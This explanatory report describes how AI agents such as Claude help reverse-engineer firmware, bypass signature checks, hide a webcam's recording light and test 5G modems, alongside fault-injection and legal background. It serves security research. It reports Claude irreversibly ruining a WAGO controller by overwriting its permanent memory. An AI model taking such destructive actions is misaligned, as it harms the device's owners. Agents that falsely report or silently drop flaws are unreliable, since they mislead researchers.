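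The Key Light, a desk lamp controlled over Wi-Fi, is a better test because its maker signs the firmware and the lamp rejects updates with an invalid signature. But the lamp checks the signature only when an update arrives, not each time it starts, and the rest of its software keeps running during the check and can interfere with it. The engineer asked Claude to look for a way to disable the check, and Claude found that anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could send the lamp a request that altered its memory and made the check accept any firmware. The engineer confirmed this with harmless modified firmware that changed the lamp's name.

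The weakness is in the lamp's network service, not its radio code. An attacker must already be on the Wi-Fi network, whereas WPSplinter works for someone outside who hasn't joined it. But as with Intel's signature check, the weakness that lets owners install their own firmware also lets an intruder do so, and here the intruder could be a guest on the network.

The engineer let Claude work on the video adapter overnight without supervision, and by morning it had produced a description of the device and a working update tool. Bishop Fox's testers had to redirect their agent twice, but the tasks were too different to show that the newer model no longer needs help. The adapter had no protection on its updates, while the SonicWall file had several layers of encryption. The lamp would be a fairer comparison, but there the engineer told Claude to target the signature check.

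The engineer mostly wanted what an ordinary owner would want. The monitor kept displaying a message about "pixel cleaning" that its settings could not turn off. The engineer also wanted to update the microphone's outdated firmware from Linux, but the new firmware was hidden inside the maker's Windows software. Making products work together in this way, known as interoperability, is one of the main legitimate reasons for lifting restrictions. The engineer concluded that owners can now open up almost any hardware with a few hours of mostly unsupervised work by an AI.

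The webcam shows the harm that the same access can do. Its green light is normally on when it is recording. Claude wrote a tool that changed the firmware to keep the light off during recording, and a test on the real camera confirmed that it worked. Researchers had previously done the same to the cameras in some older MacBooks, in an attack called iSeeYou. The Insta360 camera also tilts downwards when it is not recording, so an attentive person could still notice when it is. On the microphone, hidden functions can disable the mute button and make the mute light show the wrong state. Someone who took over the owner's computer could use such changes to record covertly. The engineer reported the findings to all the makers.

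TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* describes a similar case from the same month, in which a hobbyist on Reddit worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unlock settings that HP had hidden in the firmware of one laptop model. Claude helped change the signature check so that it always passed. The user then wrote the altered firmware to the laptop with a hardware flasher, a tool that connects directly to the memory chip. This requires physical access to the laptop, which is easy for its owner but a considerable obstacle for a data thief trying to stay unnoticed. The case also involved start-up firmware rather than wireless firmware.

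### Secure start-up

The Key Light would have been harder to modify if it had also checked its firmware at every start. Many chips can do this with a feature called secure boot. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program can check the one after it. If someone changes the stored firmware, the chip will not start it.

An attacker can get around secure boot by physically disturbing the chip. In voltage fault injection, the attacker briefly changes the supply voltage while the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right, the processor malfunctions, skips the check and starts unapproved firmware. The attacker has to find the right timing, duration and strength for the disturbance. Most attempts do nothing or restart the chip, so the search can take thousands of them.

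The ESP32, a well-studied example from the Chinese company Espressif, combines a processor with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and is cheap, so many smart-home products use it. In *Fatal Fury On ESP32* (2019), the pseudonymous researcher LimitedResults set out to break the chip's security features one by one in three months of spare time, using a $15 development board. The researcher defeated secure boot and flash encryption, which keeps the stored firmware unreadable. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Laid Bare* (2019) explained that the attacks could let someone run their own code on a locked chip and extract its firmware. The security company Riscure independently discovered the secure-boot weakness the same year.

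This gives a human baseline for agents, which suit the search because they can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. In *Glitching Edge AI*, a training session, van Woudenberg and Velegalati of the test-equipment maker Keysight describe agents that carry out the search overnight. Their target was a chip that runs image-recognition models. The agents checked what the chip detected, adjusted the voltage disturbances and tried again until the chip missed objects or reported ones that were not there.

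That chip is not a radio device, and making it misidentify objects is different from getting past secure boot. But the search method would carry over to an ESP32, because the agent would vary the same few settings and watch the chip's response. People at Keysight had already chosen the target and connected the equipment, which is also a large part of the work on an ESP32. Engineers have long used scripts to step through the settings, so an agent is useful only if it finds the right ones faster or can recover from problems that would stop a script.

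The need for physical access limits the direct harm from these attacks. In its *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (June 2026), Espressif rated the real-world impact of another voltage attack as low. That attack targets a newer chip and the circuit that encrypts its communications, not the one that protects its stored firmware. A physical attack on one device can still matter to people who own another, because all units of a model usually run the same firmware. Someone can buy one, extract its code and look for a flaw that works over the air on the rest.

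Better-protected chips also cost more to attack, and an agent cannot remove the need for expensive equipment. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi chip that has detectors for voltage and timing disturbances. The team, which belongs to the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, used a special microscope to locate the circuit that controls debugging, then fired laser pulses at it. This restored access that the chip's settings were meant to disable permanently. The team had to open the chip destructively and use about $250,000 of equipment. An agent might shorten the search for the right spot, but an attacker would still need the laser.

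Exploiting a flaw in the start-up software itself needs none of this equipment, and finding one is closer to what agents already do well. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a critical flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts most PCs, that can bypass Secure Boot, the PC version of the start-up check. The Bishop Fox agent had repeated a known result, but this flaw had apparently gone unfixed for 18 years. Google and Anthropic say their models found it independently, which suggests that a third party with a comparable model could have found it too. The flaw affects PC firmware, not radio code, and the companies' statements are weaker evidence of autonomy than a full record of the work would be.

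### Monitor mode and frame injection

The obstacle to monitor mode and frame injection is often missing or unreliable code rather than a lock. Nexmon can add both functions to some Broadcom chips, but they do not always work well. *WiFi Firmware Reverse Engineering* (PwnPacker, 2026) reports that the Wi-Fi chip in the Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a very small computer, crashed every two to five minutes when injecting many frames.

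PwnPacker found what caused the crashes and modified the firmware to prevent them, which required mapping 6,965 functions and following more than 24,000 references between parts of the code. In a five-minute test, the modified chip sent 27,982 frames without crashing. PwnPacker credits none of this to AI, so the project shows how much work is involved but isn't evidence that an agent can do it.

An agent could plausibly do much of it. Much of the work is naming functions and tracing how they call each other, which Claude did well on the SonicWall appliance. Broadcom's older chips also lack the signature check that would otherwise prevent it. A second Wi-Fi card can record whether the injected frames arrive, which gives the agent a clear result to work towards. The test needs to compare the frames' contents as well as count them, because Vanhoef and colleagues found that common network cards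 can silently alter frames.

The software that PwnPacker wanted to improve belongs to pwnagotchi, a hobby project that made an earlier, less successful use of AI. Pwnagotchi captures the messages that devices exchange when they join a protected Wi-Fi network, which people can use to test whether a password is easy to guess, on their own network or someone else's. The original version used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to choose when and how to attack. According to PwnPacker, the maintainers of a later version removed it because it used too much computing power and did not capture more messages. That system only adjusted how the chip's existing functions were used, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a modern agent could add new ones.

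### What the law allows

Separate laws cover getting past a device's lock, transmitting with modified firmware and listening to other people's traffic. None of them depends on whether a person or an AI agent did the technical work.

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions, most recently in October 2024, and one of them covers good-faith security research. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have the system owner's permission, must work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to improve security or safety. The exemption does not protect researchers from liability under other laws, such as the one against unauthorised access to computers.

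Other exemptions let owners bypass locks to repair consumer devices and to run other software on their routers. The repair exemption covers restoring a product's original functions, so it would not obviously cover adding monitor mode to a phone. If a chip's firmware is neither encrypted nor signed, there may be no lock to bypass, and Section 1201 would be less of a concern. The law also has a permanent exception for some reverse engineering for interoperability.

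The exemptions allow people to get past a lock but not to distribute tools for doing so. This has mattered a great deal in practice, because most owners could not make such a tool and had to get it from someone who could. An owner with a capable AI agent can have one made for a particular device without anyone distributing it, so the ban on distribution prevents much less than it used to.

US radio law places many of its duties on makers, as the rule for Wi-Fi devices described earlier does. Section 2.944 of the FCC's rules sets similar limits for equipment approved as a software defined radio, in which software controls how the device transmits. Makers of this equipment must also ensure that only approved software can be loaded.

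Users have obligations too. Section 302 of the Communications Act forbids them to operate radio equipment that breaks the FCC's rules, and Section 333 forbids deliberate interference with authorised communications. In 2014 the hotel company Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after staff at a Nashville hotel sent disconnection frames to block guests' own Wi-Fi hotspots. A researcher who sends the same frames on their own network, at approved power, faces much less legal risk.

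Monitor mode transmits nothing, but recording other people's communications can violate the federal Wiretap Act. In 2013 a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over data that Google's Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. The court rejected Google's argument that such data was readily accessible to the general public. It therefore matters whose traffic a security tester records, even if the network has no password.

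The European Union's 2014 Radio Equipment Directive sets the conditions for selling radio products there. Article 3(3)(i) can require a device to accept software only after the combination of device and software has been shown to comply with the rules. This applies only to classes of equipment that the European Commission selects in a further act. Under the directive's preamble, makers should not abuse such checks to keep out software from independent suppliers, the problem that later arose in the TP-Link case.

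## Researchers' accounts of confirming flaws on real hardware

An agent that reports a vulnerability has usually read code and predicted how the device will behave. The prediction can be wrong, so someone has to reproduce the behavior on the device before anyone can rely on the report.

An agent can often confirm a flaw in ordinary software by itself. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that suspected a flaw in how the core of Apple's operating systems handles a complex network protocol. Existing programs that use the protocol were too rigid to trigger the flaw, so the agent wrote its own program to act as the other party in the exchange. This confirmed the flaw, which had been in the code for more than a decade. Both sides of the exchange were software, so the agent did not need to build or buy any hardware.

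Firmware has to be emulated or tested on physical devices. Bajaj and colleagues point out that these devices are slow to work with and limited in number.

Testing over radio also requires a receiver that can follow what the device transmits. Bluetooth Low Energy devices hop between channels many times a second, and a laptop's own Bluetooth adapter normally reports only the traffic meant for the laptop. Testers may need a shielded box or room to keep their test signals from reaching nearby devices and to block outside interference. Without shielding, a missing reply could mean that the device crashed or that another network interfered with the signal.

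Some tests have to take place outdoors. Three researchers found a flaw in Ubiquiti's AirMax antennas, which carry wireless links over long distances. Plaskett (2026) reports in *Postcards From Las Vegas* that the flaw lets an attacker run code in the core of the antenna's operating system over the air. To confirm it, the team put a vulnerable antenna in a cardboard box and attacked it from a second antenna in a nearby building. The attack kept working as they carried the box away along a street in Buenos Aires. Faraday's *Update Your Ubiquiti Equipment* (2026) describes the demonstration but does not mention AI. An agent could have helped to find such a flaw, but people would still have had to carry out the outdoor test.

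### The Arizona State workflow

Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University used agents to look for flaws in operating systems, Windows drivers, web applications and firmware, following the same five phases each time. In reconnaissance, the agent works out what the target contains and where outside data enters it. Scoping narrows the search to the most relevant components and types of flaw. The agent then forms hypotheses about specific flaws, sometimes with help from a conventional tool such as a fuzzer. In verification, it runs a test against the target or has another agent examine the claim, then discards or refines whatever fails. The last phase uses the result, for example to report the flaw or write a fix.

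For the firmware study, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 access to a decompiler and the firmware of small embedded products. They asked the models which open-source projects the firmware probably included, since makers often copy in a network or Bluetooth library and then fail to update it. The models checked whether published flaws in those projects were still present. They also searched the projects' source code for new flaws, then checked whether the device could reach the suspect code. The models had to propose concrete steps for testing every candidate flaw.

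The open-source projects made the task much easier because the agent could read original source code instead of decompiler output. A speaker on *Exploring AI in Firmware Analysis*, a podcast from the firmware-security company Eclypsium, had the same experience. The speaker also warned that simply asking a model to find all the vulnerabilities in a firmware image hardly works. Bajaj and colleagues tried this and got mostly ungrounded guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong.

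The Bluetooth example shows what the verification phase adds. The agent reported an encryption flaw because the firmware set two root keys, from which a Bluetooth device can derive its other keys, to blank values. The suspicion was reasonable, since anyone can guess a blank key and, according to a comment in the source code, the blank values were there to suppress a warning and still needed to be handled properly.

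The researchers asked the agent to validate its finding. The captured Bluetooth traffic was not encrypted, and the agent recognised that the device's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys, so it withdrew the finding. Unencrypted traffic might also be a weakness if the device sends anything private, but that would be a different flaw from the one the agent reported. A maker that received the original report would have spent time fixing keys that the device did not use.

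The agent worked out that it needed this evidence and how to get it, but it could not obtain the equipment by itself. The researchers had let it plan its own validation and ask for help, and it asked them to run commands, install tools and buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a receiver that records traffic between other devices. It recommended specific brands and models based on the available resources and the software support for each device. It also needed someone to operate the Bluetooth hardware by hand so that it could install the sniffer's firmware.

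Long investigations also exceeded the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers first had the agent keep notes, but it did not update them consistently. They then created sub-agents, such as one for Bluetooth and one for GPS, so that each had to track only its own part of the firmware. In their experience, this eased the problem.

The firmware study describes the researchers' experience with the workflow and gives no success rate or count of false positives. The researchers withheld details of the products and flaws because disclosure was still under way. The study is good evidence about which steps needed people, but it does not show how often the workflow succeeds.

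### Why agents report flaws that are not real

False positives can arise because the device never runs the suspect code, as with the blank keys, or because the agent misreads the code. In their work on Windows drivers, which involved no radio, Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the agents' hypotheses were false. In some cases, the agents overlooked a length check in another function, a mistake that conventional static analysis also makes. They also produced more false reports when the decompiler got data types wrong, for example by treating a pointer to a complex record as a pointer to a single number. The team reduced these errors by improving the decompiler and having a language model give functions and variables meaningful names. Firmware analysis is likely to have similar problems, since compiled firmware usually also lacks data types and meaningful names.

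One way to catch an agent's misreadings is to test it on code people already understand. Plaskett describes a talk by Veronica and Xeno Kovah about automating the reverse engineering of Bluetooth firmware. They used the Bluetooth specification to define "waypoints", recognisable features that any firmware implementing it should contain, and gave the model written instructions for finding them. They then compared its results with known correct answers and improved the instructions. Plaskett, who has spent a lot of time reverse engineering firmware, particularly liked this step. The comparison tests whether the agent has understood the code, which it must do before it can judge whether the code is vulnerable, and does not require a radio.

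Running a test does not remove every false positive either. The Arizona State team's agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, and had run a demonstration of each one against a local copy of the site. A second round of automated checks kept only attacks a remote outsider could carry out, which halved the number. People who checked the rest by hand still found many false positives.

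Some of these attacks worked only in the test environment. Others depended on access that an attacker would not have. One automated process could expose the passwords for several important applications, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's accounts could start it. In another case, an agent reported that one user could see another user's data, but both were supposed to have access to it. The demonstrations showed how the software behaved, but not whether its owner wanted to prevent that behaviour.

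A hidden service in router firmware that accepts commands without a password is a serious flaw if it runs on routers in people's homes, but perhaps not if it runs only during factory testing. An agent can make the service respond in either case, so a response alone doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

Agents can also dismiss real flaws. Bajaj and colleagues warn that an agent may think of ten possible flaws and drop some without testing them, perhaps because of an outdated note or because it has lost track of earlier work. People will notice a false positive when they check it, but they may never learn about a real flaw that the agent discarded. *FirmAgent*, a system for finding flaws in the firmware of connected devices, combines agents with fuzzing to offset the weaknesses of each. Its developers argue that language models, like static analysis, are prone to false positives, while fuzzing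 and other methods that run the code miss many real flaws.

### Emulated routers

The most practical way to test many routers is to emulate them instead of using physical ones, and agents have made emulation much cheaper. On a sample of six firmware images, FirmCure took between 13 and 27 minutes per image to fix emulation failures and cost an average of $2.18 in model use. Hong and colleagues estimate that fixing the same failures by hand often takes several hours.

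In *FirmPilot*, Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026) tested a similar system on 10,033 Linux firmware images from makers such as Netgear, D-Link and ASUS. Separate agents repair the start-up files, the stored settings and the network connections. The system keeps a change only if the next start-up and a fixed set of network checks support it, so it does not rely on an agent's claim of success. A web service responded on 52% of the images, compared with 25% for FirmAE, the older tool that follows fixed repair rules. On a smaller collection that closely matches FirmAE's rules, the rate rose only from 79% to 82%, so the agents are most useful for unusual firmware.

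The framework around the model also mattered. Claude Code, given the same firmware and time limit but without FirmPilot's specialised structure, got a web service to respond on only 5% of the images and used 291 times as much text per image as FirmPilot. Shen and colleagues ran every agent, including Claude Code, on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, so this result is not evidence about Anthropic's models.

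FirmPilot's 52% success rate probably reflects the variety of real firmware better than FirmCure's 90.5%, which came from 21 images. Nearly half of FirmPilot's images failed, including 1,675 that the system could not unpack or register and 2,604 that failed while running. FirmCure's two failures were complex modern routers from Xiaomi and Netgear, on which its agent kept trying plausible fixes that did not work.

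An emulated router can also mislead testers because parts of it are reconstructed. Across 1,971 firmware images, FirmPilot filled in about 479,000 missing stored settings, a quarter of them for wireless and regional options. It took values from the firmware where it could and used the model to infer others. A crash might therefore result from a combination of settings that no real router has. Shen and colleagues recorded possible crashes on 1,565 images during fuzzing, but called them crash candidates rather than vulnerabilities.

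They also ran a standard set of checks for known router flaws and confirmed 193 of the results by hand, of which 30 were known vulnerabilities and 163 were authentication problems. The authentication checks mostly tried default passwords, so their results are of little use in judging routers whose owners have changed the password. The same caution applies to a poster in the symposium programme of CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security centre. It describes agents that took over emulated Netgear routers and cameras without human intervention, and default passwords were one of the ways they gained access.

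*How I Found 3 Router 0-Days and Built an AI-Assisted Firmware Emulation* (2026) describes using AI to get a TP-Link router's firmware running on a Windows computer. The firmware relied on Wi-Fi hardware, temperature sensors and network switches that the computer lacked, so the author replaced the programs that controlled them with harmless stand-ins. The AI compared failed start-ups, suggested the next likely obstacle and wrote many of the stand-ins. The author estimates that this greatly shortened work that would normally take several days.

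The author still had to decide whether each failure was a real vulnerability or just "emulation noise". One group of errors looked like unstable firmware but came from storing the running system on a Windows drive. The author kept an untouched copy of the firmware next to the modified one to distinguish TP-Link's behaviour from the effects of the repairs. The three reported flaws are in the router's USB code, a factory-test service and its administration functions, not in its radio code.

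None of these emulated routers transmits a radio signal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that FirmCure cannot analyse flaws that strictly depend on dedicated hardware or on the device's original kernel (the core of its operating system), which FirmCure replaces. Agents have made it much easier to confirm flaws in a router's web pages and network services, but confirming a flaw like WPSplinter, which an attacker reaches through Wi-Fi messages, still requires a real router or an emulator that can deliver those messages to the right code.

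### An industrial controller

The security company Forescout tried AI on a physical industrial controller made by WAGO, a computer that operates pumps and other machinery, and published a frank account of the test. The controller was on a wired network and the test involved no radio code. But as with much wireless hardware, the researchers had neither source code nor a debugger that could show what was happening inside the device.

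The researchers already had a working exploit for a known flaw in a similar WAGO model. They asked Claude to adapt it to the second model, and gave it the firmware, analysis tools and direct access to the controller. Claude was soon able to crash the device, but took much longer to make it run code of the researchers' choice. It pursued false leads, examined unrelated code and repeatedly ran out of context. A researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and help it decompile particular functions.

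The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost Forescout $535.74, excluding the earlier sessions and the researcher's time. Once Claude had identified why its attempts were failing, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes, so most of the cost went into working out how this particular controller behaved.

Partway through, the researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6, which could take in more text at once. They also told it to ask for help when unsure and showed it where the flaw was. Together, these changes make it impossible to tell how much of the later success came from the better model. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the company's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

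The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling the device remotely. One of its tests overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and ruined the device. Claude was following instructions, but nothing in the set-up prevented it from making irreversible changes. An emulated controller would have restarted. Anyone who lets an agent experiment on physical routers or phones needs spare devices, a way to restore their firmware, or limits on what the agent can write to the device.

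Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller. This contrasts with Kaiser's estimate of the time he saved, although both are experts' guesses, not measurements.

### What people still do

Much of the remaining physical work is setup. Kaiser had connected his modem and its debugging tools before PentesterLab's account of the agent's work begins, and the Arizona State researchers had to obtain a sniffer. A lab can do much of this once and then let agents reuse the equipment. Peter Geissler's remote lab, described earlier, is an example, although OrangeCon's announcement gives no results for 20 devices at once.

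In the conference talk *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, Plogas goes further and promises "zero human intervention". In the demonstration, agents running on a small computer examine a device's debugging port, extract secrets from its firmware and intercept its traffic through a Wi-Fi access point they control. Someone presumably chose the device and connected it to the computer first. If so, the agents were unattended in the sense used here, but the experiment still needed a person. People also have to replace ruined devices and move equipment when testing range.

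Agents have taken over more of the technical preparation. Faraday built a system to analyse firmware from a disposable vape whose chip used an undocumented instruction set. In about two and a half hours, and for roughly $25 of computing, the system produced a working extension for the decompiler Ghidra that turned the raw bytes into readable functions. Iooss and Campana, by contrast, had to add support for Intel's Wi-Fi processor themselves. Faraday's *No Spec, No Problem* reports that the system recovered about 98% of the instructions in a check on a well-documented processor, and that ordinary code without any AI calls did roughly 91% of that work.

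Judgement is harder to delegate to an agent. When the Arizona State team tried to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, the agent diagnosed the original crash in several hours without manual effort, but then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections. A human expert got past it by using an unrelated part of the networking code, and the agent could then continue. The expert could also rule out unsuitable techniques in advance, while the agent had to try them first. Such knowledge is especially valuable on a physical device, because each failed attempt requires a restart and may damage the hardware.

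People also decided how much evidence was enough. In the Bluetooth case, the agent corrected itself only after a person insisted on validation. That instruction is easy to build into an agent framework, and FirmPilot already requires every repair to pass a test. Writing a test for whether a behaviour is a flaw is much harder, because that depends on how the maker intended the device to work and who can reach it in practice.

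Newer models probably need less correction than those used in the Arizona State firmware study and the Forescout experiment. Claude Opus 5 worked on the video adapter overnight without supervision, which is some evidence of this, but the adapter was a much easier target than the controller. For a direct comparison, researchers could repeat the controller or Bluetooth task with a newer model and count how often a person had to step in.

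## Controlled tests of phone modems and other radio protocol code

Software can detect a crash automatically, unlike most other signs of a flaw in radio code. A phone's operating system usually records modem crashes, so a test program can send a message and then check the log. This lets researchers run hundreds of tests on real phones and compare methods under the same conditions, which the case reports did not allow.

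One such system, ConSeT, found seven previously unknown flaws in the modems of 5G phones. Qiqing Huang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo and Texas A&M University describe it in *Semantics Over Syntax*. A language model extracted rules from the 5G standard, and ordinary software turned those rules into tests.

### Messages a phone accepts from strangers

A phone and a base station have to exchange messages to authenticate each other, and the phone first needs settings for the radio connection. It tunes in to the base station and asks for a connection, and the base station replies with a set-up message containing the settings. Because authentication begins only afterwards, the phone has to act on a set-up message that has no encryption and no proof of who sent it.

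*5GHOUL*, by Garbelini, Shang and colleagues, explains how an attacker can use this. Phones connect to the stronger signal, so a fake base station close to the victim can take the place of the real one. The attacker needs a laptop and a programmable radio, which together cost roughly $1,800 to $2,600, but doesn't need any details of the victim's SIM card. The fake base station fails at authentication, but by then the phone has already processed the set-up message.

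The standard uses a formal notation called ASN.1 to define which fields a set-up message can contain and which values each field allows. One typical message had 939 fields. The standard also has many rules about how fields relate to each other, but it states these only in English. A message can therefore satisfy the formal definitions and still contradict the standard, just as a travel booking can contain two valid dates with the return before the departure. A modem may crash when it tries to apply such settings if its programmers didn't expect the contradiction.

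Older tests often relied on garbled messages, which Hongxin Hu, who leads the ConSeT project, called "the digital equivalent of shouting nonsense" in Page (2026), *AI spots hidden security flaws in hundreds of 5G smartphone models*. A modem can reject many of these as soon as it tries to decode them, but a contradictory message gets through the decoder to the code behind it.

### From the standard to a test

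ConSeT tests four kinds of rule. Range rules limit the value of a single field. Presence rules specify what the phone should do when an optional field is missing, such as keep the old value or clear it. The other two kinds are dependencies between fields, either within one information element (a named group of related settings) or across two. Ordinary software extracts the range and presence rules directly from the formal definitions. Huang and colleagues used the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only for the dependencies.

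ConSeT starts with a genuine set-up message and decodes it into a list of fields, their values and the values they allow. To collect evidence about a pair of fields, a script then searches the standard for words such as "shall", "only if" and "depends on", takes the two lines before and after each one, and keeps the passage only if it mentions both fields. The script has to allow for different spellings and abbreviations because the standard's prose often doesn't use a field's formal name.

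GPT-4o receives these passages with the formal definitions of the two fields. It must either write a rule in a small formal language, quoting the sentence that supports it, or answer that there is no rule. Its instructions are to use no other information about 5G.

One of the paper's examples is a rule about the channel a phone uses to send control information to the base station. One field selects the channel's format and another sets how many blocks of spectrum it occupies. If the format is "format 0", the number of blocks must be 1. Ordinary software then matches the names in the proposed rule to actual fields, checks that the formal definitions allow both values, and rewrites the rule in a standard form. The software discards the rule if a name could refer to more than one field.

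For each accepted rule, ConSeT changes as little of the original message as possible to break that rule and no other. A test base station sends the altered message to the phone, and software monitors the phone for a crash or a lost connection. If the modem crashes, the researchers know which rule the message broke, and this helps the manufacturer find the mistake.

This design limits the harm from many of the model's errors. If GPT-4o invents a rule, the result is usually a harmless message and about a minute of wasted testing. Missing a real rule is worse because nobody tests for it. The paper does not report how many of the extracted rules were correct or how many real ones the model missed.

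### Field pairs, tokens and cost

GPT-4o processed 11,005 field pairs and proposed 217 rules, or about one for every 50 pairs. Of the rules, 66 concerned fields in the same information element and 151 fields in different ones. The work took 1.38 hours and used 36.43 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), of which 35.09 million were input.

At OpenAI's standard 2025 prices for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, reading the standard cost about $101. *5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a modem-testing agent, lists prices for six newer models. At those prices, the same number of tokens would cost between $16 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus and $216 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are small sums compared with the cost of the phones, the radio equipment and the researchers' time. The standard also has to be read only once, since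 the same rules apply to every phone.

The paper's design section gives different pair counts, 7,019 within information elements and 3,178 across them. Huang and colleagues explain that these are the candidate pairs before the evidence was packaged for the model. This explains why the count within elements fell to 1,482, since the standard often has no passage that mentions both fields, but not why the count across elements rose to 9,523. The higher count is almost exactly three times 3,178, and the rule language has three special forms for rules across elements, so the model may have seen each pair about three times. If so, it examined far fewer than 11,005 different pairs.

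The team also tested how much the model depended on the evidence. The main standards document, which alone runs to more than a thousand pages, was enough for only nine of the 66 rules within elements, and the other 57 required passages from outside it. With just the formal definitions, the model produced no rules, but this was inevitable because every accepted rule had to quote a sentence.

The useful information was therefore scattered through a large amount of prose, which is a good reason to use a language model. But a modern model may not have been necessary. Other researchers had used older language-processing methods to extract test ideas from the 4G standard in 2021, and Huang and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with such methods or with an expert writing rules by hand.

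### Results on phones and on an open-source modem

The team tested eight phones, four with MediaTek chips, two with Qualcomm chips and two Google Pixels, and concentrated on set-up messages. Three of the seven new flaws were in MediaTek modems and four in Qualcomm's. MediaTek rated its three as high severity and gave them CVE identifiers, the industry's standard reference numbers for vulnerabilities. When the paper appeared, Qualcomm had acknowledged two of its four and was still reviewing the others. The tests found no new flaws in the Pixels, although Page reports that the team has since found modem flaws affecting Google and Apple devices.

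According to Huang and colleagues, the confirmed flaws affect 64 chipsets and more than 542 phone models. They tested only eight phones, so these totals depend on makers' bulletins and a phone-comparison website that lists each model's chips. The totals count models on the market, and the number of vulnerable phones in use depends on how many people own each model and how many of those owners have installed the fixes.

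All seven flaws cause a loss of service. In many cases the phone could not reconnect until someone restarted it, which would also prevent emergency calls. Huang and colleagues did not look for ways to steal data or run code on the modem. Some logs were consistent with memory corruption, which can sometimes allow an attacker to do more than interrupt service, but the researchers could not see inside the commercial modems and claimed only loss of service.

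They also ran the tests in simulation on the phone software of OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G project. Here they could see where in the code the program failed, and they counted 29 distinct crash sites.

| Kind of rule | Source of the rule | New flaws in phones | Crash sites in the open-source modem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of one field | Formal definitions | 1 | 16 |
| Presence of an optional field | Formal definitions | 0 | 5 |
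| Dependency within an element | GPT-4o | 4 | 8 |
| Dependency across elements | GPT-4o | 2 | 3 |

The crash sites add up to 32 because different kinds of test sometimes reached the same place.

The language model contributed much more on the phones than on the open-source modem, OpenAirInterface. Six of the seven phone flaws came from rules of the kinds that GPT-4o extracted. On OpenAirInterface, those rules reached at most 11 of the 29 crash sites, so at least 18 required only ordinary parsing. A likely reason is that commercial makers had already tested their modems against out-of-range values, while OpenAirInterface is partly unfinished. Its code is written to stop at 67 places if it meets an unsupported option.

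This count of the phone flaws probably understates what simple range checks can do, because the single range finding covers several crash points in different information elements. Seven findings are also too few for a reliable percentage. Still, the extracted rules exposed flaws in widely used commercial modems, which is stronger evidence of the model's value than crashes in research software.

ConSeT does not fit any of the three grades of autonomy because the language model does not run the investigation. GPT-4o answered the same type of question thousands of times without examining a phone or its firmware, and software written by the researchers did everything else. ConSeT also handles each message separately, so it cannot test rules that depend on what the phone and base station exchanged earlier. The extraction step also works on other standards. Huang and colleagues used it to derive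 rules for two protocols inside the mobile network, but they have not tested any equipment with those rules.

### Fewer tests than enumeration

Huang and colleagues compared ConSeT with enumeration, which uses no language model and tries the possible values of every pair of fields. The 939 fields in the sample message form 440,391 pairs, so they picked 6,000 at random and ran both methods on the open-source modem. Enumeration generated 30,600 messages and ConSeT generated 1,458. At 45 seconds per message, enumeration took 15.94 days and ConSeT took 0.76 days. Enumerating all the pairs at the same rate would take more than three years.

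ConSeT thus needed about 21 times fewer tests, but the paper doesn't report how many crashes each method found, so readers can't tell whether ConSeT missed flaws that enumeration caught, or how many crashes each method produced per day. The enumeration averaged about five messages per pair, which seems too few to cover every combination when fields have many possible values. At least three of its failures were deliberate stops at unsupported features, which matter little for security.

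In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compare ConSeT with a method whose changes respected the formal definitions but ignored the rules between fields. The comparison used the time limits of radio testing, where restarting the test network for every test allows about 1,551 tests a day. They state that ConSeT found substantially more varied crashes, but again give no numbers.

### Modem testing without language models

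Established modem fuzzers are a more demanding standard than full enumeration, which few testers would choose. Garbelini and colleagues' tool, 5Ghoul, intercepts and alters messages sent from a test base station to a phone. It learns the normal order of messages from recorded traffic. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps and varies the changes that worked best, to reach as many stages of the exchange as possible. 5Ghoul found 12 previously unknown flaws in tests on seven commercial devices and OpenAirInterface. Ten were in Qualcomm and MediaTek modems, which are used in more than 710 phone models, and six of those ten were high severity.

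*LLFuzz* (Hoang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) focused on the lower layers of the cellular protocols, which split data into packets and schedule their transmission. The fuzzer takes the packet structures from the standard so that the modem does not discard the tests early. In tests on 15 commercial modems from five vendors, it found nine previously unknown memory corruption flaws, and the total on the project's website later rose to 11. Memory corruption is potentially more serious than the loss of service that ConSeT demonstrated, because it can allow an attacker to run code.

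Both tools work on real phones over the air. Glockow and Shriwas, of the security company SRLabs, instead used emulation in *Hexagon-Fuzz* to test Qualcomm's modems, whose unusual processor design, Hexagon, had few analysis tools. They combined existing emulators into a free tool that starts an iPhone's modem firmware on an ordinary computer and measures which code each test reaches. Users still have to get the firmware into a suitable state and choose the functions to test. The researchers reported no new flaws with the release, so it is evidence of what researchers can now examine, not of how many flaws they will find.

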